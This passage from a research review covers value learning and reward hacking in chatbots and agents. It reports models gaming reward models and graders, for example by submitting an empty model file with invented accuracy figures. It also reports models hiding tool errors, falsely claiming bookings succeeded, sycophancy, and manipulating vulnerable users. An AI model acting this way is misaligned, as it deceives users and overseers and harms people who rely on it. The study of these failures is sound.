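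In Terminal-Bench v2.1, agents solve long tasks in a computer terminal and a program checks the result. In a test on this benchmark, models with 35 and 375 billion parameters each proposed four or eight actions per turn, and a second model chose one. Success rates rose by 5–10%, and agents repeated failed commands less often. Proposing only two actions per turn made almost no difference.

The model that chose among actions was always stronger than the one that proposed them. On their own, the proposing models solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks, while the choosing models solved 82% and 88%. Using the stronger model alone would therefore have been simpler than having it correct the smaller one. Bhandari and colleagues call the approach more of a thought experiment than a practical method because of the computation it requires. They also prove that the procedure improves a policy if the chosen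 actions have a non-negative advantage on average, so the selector does not have to be right every time. Their experiments do not compare the procedure with a trained critic, which would have to perform well enough to justify training it.

### A comparison with human ratings

None of these experiments used human ratings as the reward. Most rewards came from programs, and the phone experiment relied on Gemini. A program can score a thousand attempts with little effort, which favours averaging over many attempts. Learning from old conversations matters much more if each outcome needs a real user. Human ratings also vary from person to person. A critic can average this variation over many similar conversations, while a group of eight attempts contains only eight ratings. Both points favour critics, but researchers have tested neither directly.

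A decisive comparison would start with several thousand conversations between real users and a chatbot, each with the user's final rating. Researchers would fit one reward model to these ratings and keep it fixed for every method. The conversations should come in groups of about 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns, each with an important choice near the start, such as whether to ask a question, so that the distance between the choice and its outcome varies.

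All methods would train the same language model, with at least 7 billion parameters, because much of the evidence against backups comes from far smaller models. The first round would use only the recorded conversations and compare imitation of the best ones, Monte Carlo returns, and turn-level critics with short and long backups. The second round would use new conversations and compare PPO with a small critic to GRPO and VinePPO. Each method would get the same total compute, including critic training, extra continuations and simulated user replies. If PPO's critic uses a third of the budget, GRPO should get 50% more attempts than PPO.

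Users who played no part in the training would then compare the resulting chatbots. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 400 comparisons for each pair of methods at each length, the same number as for the effect of a single message. Each method would also need several training runs.

If errors accumulate along the chain of estimates, short backups should do worse relative to Monte Carlo returns as conversations get longer. They should do relatively better if combining good openings with good endings matters more than those errors, especially where the recorded chatbots often wasted a good opening. If GRPO performs as well as PPO even at 20 turns, with each user reply counted towards its budget, developers would have little reason to train a critic for conversations.

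## What value learning does to errors in a learned reward

A critic trained on a reward model's scores can mispredict those scores, or it can predict them accurately when the scores themselves misjudge what people want. Better value learning reduces only the first kind of error. It may make the second more harmful, because a policy with accurate value estimates more reliably reaches outcomes that the reward model overrates.

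### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose a chatbot can continue a conversation in ten equally good ways, and its Q-estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 0.77 on average, because taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. A Bellman backup then uses this maximum as the target for the previous step. If the previous step also offers ten equally good actions, each leading to such a choice, its highest estimate is too high by at least 1.5 on average.

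The overestimate grows with the number of actions. With two actions instead of ten, it is only 0.28, so backups favour messages that leave many untested continuations open. For the clear request from earlier, answering at once is worth 0.9 and asking a needless question is worth 0.8. If the question leaves ten equally good continuations and their estimates have errors of 0.1, the best-looking one is overrated by 0.15. The question then appears to be worth 0.95, and the chatbot learns to ask it.

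A chatbot can correct such mistakes if it keeps talking to users, because it sends the overrated message and gets a worse result than predicted. If it learns only from recorded conversations, it never tries that message and the mistake remains, which is how plain Q-learning went wrong for Jaques and colleagues.

Training two Q-networks from different random starting points can reduce the overestimate. In double Q-learning, one network picks the action and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the second network's error for the chosen action averages zero, and the overestimate disappears. Twin Q-networks, a more cautious variant, use the lower of the two estimates for every action before taking the maximum. This reduces the overestimate in the example from 0.77 to about 0.34. Both calculations are optimistic because networks trained on the same data tend to have similar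 errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, double Q-learning still overestimates by 0.46.

Conservative penalties instead lower the values of actions that the recordings don't contain. A common version is the third term of ILQL's loss, which for a recorded action a can also be written as

α · ( log Σ e^Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Minimising this term pushes the highest estimates down hardest. An unrecorded message with an estimate of 2 gets about seven times the downward push of one with an estimate of 0. But the policy may also underrate a good message that the recorded chatbots never tried.

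These remedies address errors in the critic. Two Q-networks trained on the same reward model share all of its mistakes, so taking the lower estimate doesn't remove them. A conservative penalty helps where the reward model misjudges unusual text, because it keeps the policy away from such text. But it also keeps the policy close to messages that are common in the recordings, including any that the reward model scores too highly. ILQL uses both remedies but still collapsed onto a few stock replies when Snell and colleagues trained it hard on predicted upvotes.

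### A frozen reward model in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration of errors in the reward itself. The researchers combined deep Q-learning with preference feedback in nine video games. The agent first imitated an expert player. A reward model then learned from comparisons of short clips (25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds), and the Q-network learned from the reward model's predictions. In most runs, a program compared the clips by game score, which the agent never saw, so the researchers could check whether play improved when the predicted reward rose.

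In normal training, the reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived, up to 6,800 in total. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not significantly improve the result in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent did much worse than in normal training, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell.

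The researchers chose all three games because points are hard to reach in them. Their videos show the loopholes, and their analysis suggests that timing is one cause. The reward models matched the true score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at the wrong moment.

Suppose that picking up a treasure earns 1 point, but the reward model spreads this point over the 25 steps before the pickup, at 0.04 each. The predicted rewards for a clip of the whole approach still add up to 1, which is correct. But an agent that waits indefinitely just short of the treasure can collect 0.04 at every step, for a discounted total of 4 at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone found similar positive circuits in human praise.

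The remedy in this study was to keep collecting comparisons. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, annotators mark those clips as worse, and the reward model stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. In normal training, scores sometimes dipped temporarily, especially with noisy labels.

New labels can't correct a mistake that the annotators keep making. In a smaller set of runs, contractors made the comparisons. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, although the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

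The study does not show whether Q-learning made these failures more likely, because Ibarz and colleagues trained only Q-learning agents on the frozen reward models. A policy-gradient agent might have found the same loopholes. They did compare their Q-learning scores with those of an earlier policy-gradient agent trained with roughly similar numbers of labels, and each method did better in some games. Q-learning scored 1,600 to the policy-gradient agent's 0 in Enduro, but 3,000 to its 10,000 in Beamrider.

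### Old rewards in stored experience

Q-learning stores past interactions and learns from them many times. If each stored step keeps its original reward, updating the reward model leaves those rewards outdated. Suppose an early reward model gives a certain kind of message +0.5 and a corrected one gives it −0.5. If nine tenths of the stored examples of that message date from before the correction, the average reward across all of them is still +0.4, and the Q-function continues to favour that kind of message. Methods such as PPO, which don't reuse old data, largely avoid this problem.

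*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept old interactions and recalculated all their rewards whenever the reward model changed. Before collecting any feedback, it rewarded simulated robots for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first comparisons would show varied behaviour. In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A PPO baseline trained on preferences did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even in runs with 2,100 comparisons.

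PEBBLE differs from this baseline in several ways, so the overall result doesn't show what relabelling contributed. In a separate experiment on a four-legged robot, relabelling alone clearly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further. A program supplied the preferences in these tests, but Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves in a few demonstrations. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had learned to get the maximum score using one leg, and they trained it to use both with 200 comparisons.

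Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar, storing interactions without rewards and calculating the rewards from the current reward model each time the agent learned from a batch. Relabelling solves only part of the problem, because it updates the rewards but not the Q-values learned from them. With one-step backups, a change in the final rating of a ten-turn conversation takes ten rounds of updates to reach the first turn. For a language model, relabelling would also mean running a large reward model over every stored conversation each time that reward model is updated.

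### Adding up the scores of many steps

A process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, gives faster feedback than a model that scores only the result, but it lets a policy collect many good scores without solving the task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in mathematics in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on human judgments of whether each step was correct, then used its scores to train several language models.

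The paper prints the scores of a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps only plan the work, and the other six carry it out:

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

The rewards for all nine steps add up to 2.54, while those for the three planning steps alone add up to 2.71. Training on the sum therefore makes planning more likely and most of the solving steps less likely. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to talk about a problem without solving it.

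Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In the example, the first seven steps get −0.70 and the last two get 0, so the planning gets no credit from a solution that later goes wrong. A long solution can no longer gain a high value just by adding steps. In practice, they multiplied each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with weights that sum to one across a solution, and left the rest of the training code unchanged. They used a small T of 0.1, which makes the lowest score dominate.

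With summed scores, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When training used the minimum score instead, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. It also needed about 30% as many training steps as that model to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

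Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from a single competition, AMC23. Without AMC23, the average would be 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for training on answers alone. On a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, the combination led 47.6% to 43.8%, and that lead does not depend on one benchmark.

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used process scores alone, the model eventually learned to write almost nothing, such as "Thank you." or an empty response. In the main run, this happened at step 270. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding easy steps, but it favours stopping before a difficult one. If the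 model in the example had stopped after planning, its lowest score would have risen from −0.70 to 0.75.

These problems come from defining a step's return as a sum of later scores, so they can affect any algorithm that gives a step credit for what follows. MONA avoids them by counting only the current step's scores. A learned value function did not cause them, since the main experiments used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which has no critic. A version with a critic performed similarly and took about 30% longer per training pass.

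The minimum also fits mathematics better than conversation, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, while a conversation may need a message that users dislike at first. Suppose a rater gives a clarifying question 0.4 and the answer that follows it 0.9, while a direct answer gets 0.5. Under the minimum, asking is worth only 0.4, so the chatbot answers directly and loses the foresight that value learning was supposed to provide.

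### Over-optimisation without a critic

Reward models also fail under methods that do not learn values. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The study is old by the field's standards and used GPT-3 models of at most 6 billion parameters, but later work still builds on its design. A large reward model, called the gold model, stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a policy against one of them and tracked the policy's gold score.

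They used two methods. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy at all. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

PPO: R = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the curve, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

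Part of the effect comes from selecting for lucky errors, which also inflates Q-values. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance as the true score, then on average only half of any gain in the score is real. Such noise slows progress, but Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot make the gold score fall, so the reward models must also fail in other ways on responses unlike those in their training data.

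Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the PPO curve also accurately fitted results from methods such as DPO. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality.

More human data helps, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

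√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 41%. If K grows faster than log M, the policy moves further than the data can support. Aouad and colleagues prove the upper limit for any policy that learns from the comparisons, in a simplified model where each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. No choice of learning algorithm gets around such a limit, though both the proof and the experiments concern single responses.

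### Stacked questions and galactic stories

Current models exploit reward models in the same way, including over several turns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for clinical counselling and creative writing. For counselling, the reward model had learned from the judgments of clinical psychologists. The score it gave rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. For creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

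The responses had become formulaic. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and many ended with a question that offered two options. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. None of these habits is harmful in a single response, so a rater who sees one response at a time has little reason to object.

When Baldo and colleagues trained on whole conversations, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Each conversation had a simulated patient and up to four counsellor replies, and the reward was the average score of the replies. Using whole conversations might have helped, because the reward model's input then includes the policy's earlier replies and so shows when it keeps repeating itself. Asking questions is often good counselling, but the policy learned to overdo it and returned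 to some of the same habits, including stacked questions, which ask the patient several things at once.

Their remedy, called Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a new penalty for it. Another model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them, and the final creative writing score was 60.5 rather than 54.8. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged MindEval, which could have favoured the method, but Dynalize also scored higher with Kimi-K3 as the judge. All these judges are language models, and no patients took part.

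Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found, then started again. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. Accuracy on test comparisons, a standard measure, barely changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. The result agrees with the Atari experiments, in which continually correcting the reward model worked but freezing it did not, however good it had been at the start. The policy learned through a variant of GRPO without a critic, so reward hacking can occur and persist over several turns without a learned value function.

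### Longer chains of tool use

Tool-using agents can often access the files that determine their score, so they can exploit more than a reward model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that it never opened the trained model file. The model then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

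The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, the shares for the two Claude models were 1.8% and 1.2%. Protecting the files and checks better cut the average share from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant loss in honest success.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needs the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five. Thaman thinks the likely reason is that the fifth step is the first the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. If so, length matters less than whether the agent can tell if its honest work is good enough. The evidence for the jump is thin, because each model attempted only five chains of each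 length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five exploited chains out of 65.

Thaman compares R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but relies more on supervised training. V3 exploited a task in only 0.6% of runs. The models' entire post-training differs, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, and R1-Zero still had the highest exploit rate in the benchmark.

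### What backups could add

If the critic's Q-values were always correct under the current reward model, overestimation and the problem with stored rewards would disappear. Badly timed rewards, easy steps and stacked questions would remain a problem for any algorithm that optimises the flawed reward, because exploiting them does earn more reward.

Backups could still make one kind of exploit easier to learn, because they can join parts of different conversations. Suppose an exploit needs two moves, each of which occurs independently in 1% of conversations. GRPO can reinforce the combination only after a conversation contains both, which happens about once in 10,000 conversations. A Q-learner with 10,000 recorded conversations has about 100 examples of each move. If its network treats the histories in those two sets of examples as similar, backups can pass the reward for the second move back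 to the first, even if no recorded conversation contains both.

Q-learning can assemble exploits through the same stitching that lets it combine a good opening with a good ending, so developers can't easily prevent the first without losing the second. But repeated backups brought only small gains in the dialogue experiments, so Q-learning may not be good at assembling exploits either.

### One flawed reward model, several algorithms

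A direct test would train several algorithms on the same flawed reward model and compare them at equal distances from the reference policy. As in the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large gold model could replace human labelers. It would label about 20,000 pairs of whole conversations. A smaller reward model would learn from these labels and then stay frozen.

The researchers would also build two known flaws into the smaller model. One would be a bonus for any message with three or more questions. The other would be a larger bonus, given only if the chatbot's first message replaces the user's request with an easier one and its last message reports success. Replacing the request should slightly lower the reward by itself, so that the later bonus is the only incentive to do it.

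The test would compare one-step training, best-of-n over whole conversations, GRPO, PPO with a critic, and turn-level Q-learning. Q-learning would need three versions: one with a single network, one with twin networks, and one with a conservative penalty. All would start from the same language model and practise with the same simulated user, so the test would not cover whether the trained models influence what real users want.

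Researchers would save each policy when its KL divergence, summed over all the chatbot's messages in a conversation, reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16. Best-of-n could be compared only at the smaller values, because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching 4 requires choosing from about 150 conversations each time, and reaching 8 requires about 8,100.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is not quite fair, because a policy can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different algorithms have optimised. The comparison should therefore be repeated at equal scores from the flawed reward model.

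For the methods with a critic, each conversation would provide three numbers: the critic's prediction at the start, the flawed reward model's score at the end, and the gold score. If these average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the critic overestimates the reward model's score by 0.1, and the reward model overestimates the gold score by 0.2. Twin networks should reduce the critic's error. If they leave the reward model's error unchanged, remedies for critic overestimation don't protect against a bad reward.

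The planted flaws would show whether backups matter. If Q-learning and GRPO exploit both flaws equally often at the same score, value learning is acting like any other strong optimiser. If Q-learning uses the two-move exploit more often but stacks questions no more than GRPO does, that is probably because it can pass reward back through separate conversations. The experiment should use several flawed reward models, since the policy that Baldo and colleagues trained on a repaired model found mostly new habits to exploit.

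## Whether human judgments stay reliable over long interactions

The usual way to correct a flawed reward model is to collect new human judgments, but over a long interaction those judgments can also be wrong, in ways that a more accurate critic doesn't fix. A rater may see only part of what the assistant did, or may have to judge it before knowing the consequences. The assistant may also change what the rater believes or wants.

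### An error message that nobody sees

Assistants that use tools do much of their work out of the user's sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people rate such work from an incomplete record. In their example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The rater sees only the log, and the assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves no trace there.

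The table assumes that the rater dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than a reported one.

| What happened | What the log contains | True return | Return the rater infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error reported | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing about CUDA | −5 | −2 |
| Installation not attempted | Nothing about CUDA | 1 | −2 |

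The last two outcomes leave the same log, so a rater who considers them equally likely gives both the average, −2. If the installation works half the time, an assistant that reports its failures averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. An assistant that hides them averages 3, but the rater's scores for it average 4.5, so training favours hiding failures.

A hidden failure appears to be worth 1 − p(5 + r), where p is the probability the rater assigns to a failure being hidden when the log reports none, and r is the extra penalty for hiding it. Hiding a failure looks better than reporting it whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, as in the table, reporting looks better only if the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

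Too much suspicion causes a different mistake. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. Not attempting it is worth 1, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4, so the assistant learns to attempt a nearly hopeless installation openly, so the rater can see that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang, Foote and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the profitable hiding of failures deceptive inflation. They prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't truly optimal must show at least one of these faults relative to an optimal policy that looks worse. Unlimited comparisons would not prevent this. The analysis also covers Inverse Preference Learning and DPO.

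One small test fitted rewards to a simulated rater's choices and computed the optimal Q-function by value iteration. Ordinary reward learning led to the wrong policy in all four cases. An algorithm given what the rater saw and believed found the right policy in three of them, though once by luck. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's comparisons can't determine a separate value for each outcome. A reward function that fits every comparison perfectly may therefore still favour suppressing errors.

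Developers could show some raters the complete record, but it may run to thousands of lines. Questioning the assistant would take less time, but raters would have to know whether its answers were true. Comparing whole conversations, as in MTPO, doesn't help either if the transcripts leave out the tool calls.

### Rating a purchase before and after delivery

A rater who reads a whole conversation can still misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees the features of three products. The user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. The user's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided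 by the price paid.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, the user buys nothing, and the utility is 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that the cheapest television does. If the user is 90% sure of this claim, the purchase seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, although its actual utility is −1. A user who rates the chatbot before delivery therefore prefers the dishonest answer.

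When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate ratings from simulated users, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions met the 8K requirement when neither did.

Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates the outcome. The evaluator compares the chatbot's service with an alternative only after seeing that outcome. If the simulator doesn't read the conversation, the chatbot's persuasive claims can't bias the simulation, though the simulator may still make other mistakes.

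Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the user and the evaluator in training and supplied 10,000 comparisons per task. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per version. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and returns counted as regret.

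| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's initial ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, well within the standard error of about 0.14, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings were related to true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but found no significant relation for the other chatbot. Training an honest chatbot to please people can therefore make their immediate ratings uninformative.

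The study was short and simple. Participants chose from fixed questions and received prepared answers, and the "delivery" was a message that arrived moments later. The requirement was clear, so participants could easily see whether the advice had been good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their form of simulation may be too simple for decisions with many stages.

Another objection, from the MONA experiments, is that approval based on outcomes rewards an agent for steering those outcomes. In the shop, steering does little harm because a fixed rule defines a good outcome. The risk is greater if the outcome is how the user feels afterwards, because a chatbot can then be rewarded for talking someone into a bad decision that briefly feels good.

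### Bad advice that pays off later

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a case of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A simulated user asks whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling, then makes a choice and continues the conversation. By design, users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

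Part of the reward for this advice comes from the rating of a later message. Training on the whole conversation credits that part to the advice, which one-step training would not do. Hindsight makes the problem worse here, because the pleasant experience comes before the last rating and the damage comes after it. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happier with a chatbot.

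They used three other settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to provide it.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

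The booking result is an example of deceptive inflation in a language model. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot stopped mentioning it.

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations in which it replied once or twice. A language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the algorithm selected the top 1/16 and bottom 1/16 of conversations by average score. It then made the replies in the top group more probable and those in the bottom group less probable. This method is a multi-turn version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs and has no critic. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

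### Two users in a hundred

Most people would not praise a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice almost only to them. When the background information did not mention gullibility, the chatbot used other cues.

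A developer who looked at averages would probably miss this. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language or sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The researchers also read the written reasoning of a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users, but it gave little warning because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

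Two remedies had limited success. The first was to mix examples from safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all. The filter caught this less often because doubts about a trip can be reasonable. In the therapy task, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

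Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the chatbots behaved no worse than with one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their algorithm being too weak, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Nobody tested that prediction in these settings with methods such as ArCHer. The experiments also involved no real users, partly because deliberately exposing people to such chatbots would be unethical.

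### When the user's preferences change

So far, the user has wanted the same thing throughout and has only been mistaken about how to get it. A long series of conversations can also change what someone wants. Suppose a chatbot suggests how a user should spend each evening. The user rates an evening with friends at 6 and an evening with the chatbot at 2. After three evenings with the chatbot, however, the user starts to rate them at 8. Over twenty evenings, the totals are

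friends: 20 × 6 = 120

chatbot: 3 × 2 + 17 × 8 = 142

With γ = 1, a Q-function trained on these ratings assigns a higher value to the chatbot because it adds up the ratings as if the same person had given them all. One-step training compares only the immediate ratings, 2 and 6, and leads the model to suggest an evening with friends. A longer horizon creates an incentive to change the user, even if every rating is sincere.

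Judging by the user's original preferences would remove that incentive, since twenty evenings with the chatbot would then be worth only 40. But the same numbers could describe someone who takes up the piano and finds the first three evenings tedious. Judging by the original preferences would rule out the piano too, although many people are glad to have acquired such an interest.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (MDP). An ordinary MDP evaluates every step with one reward function, while a Dynamic Reward MDP has a family of reward functions R_θ. The parameter θ describes the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then have different rewards under the earlier and later θ, and the mathematics doesn't determine which should count.

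The paper compares eight ways of defining what such a system should optimise. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Hindsight feedback does not remove this choice. Liang and colleagues define utility using a fixed set of preferences, so their theory does not cover a chatbot that changes what the user will later consider a good outcome.

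### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Evidence from deployed systems is less controlled, but it comes from real users. None of the companies involved says it used Q-learning, so the following cases are evidence about the feedback signal, not the algorithm.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had not isolated the effect of the ratings, and it thinks the model's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

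The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, but a trial that measures immediate approval can't show that a model has learned to seek it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

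OpenAI describes a training process that uses rewards to score the model's answer to a prompt. This resembles the one-step recipe, so a short optimisation horizon didn't prevent sycophancy. One-step training protects users only if the person giving approval thinks ahead, and someone who has just received a compliment may not. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

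### A new model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a faster version of this process at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor releases a version of its coding model, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the model, all in about five hours. Using real users instead of simulated ones removes the errors that a simulator introduces. The share of the model's edits that users kept was 2.28% higher than with the previous version, and there were 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

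The model also found two loopholes. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The second loophole arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and code it had not written could not lower its score. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

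Clarifying questions can therefore be the right choice when a request is ambiguous, but they can also be a way to avoid bad ratings when the request is clear. A reward has to distinguish the two cases, and this one let the model avoid bad ratings by asking in either case.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide, because people trying to get work done complain when a model cheats. That is plausible for the two loopholes they found. Both came from how Cursor calculated the reward, and the second showed up in an overall statistic. The argument is less reassuring about behaviour that users like or that affects only a small group.

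Timing also limits what user feedback can capture. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but a flaw in the code may take months to cause trouble. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns. Users would then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, but feedback would be rarer and assigning credit among the agent's many steps would be harder.

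### Conversations that users may regret

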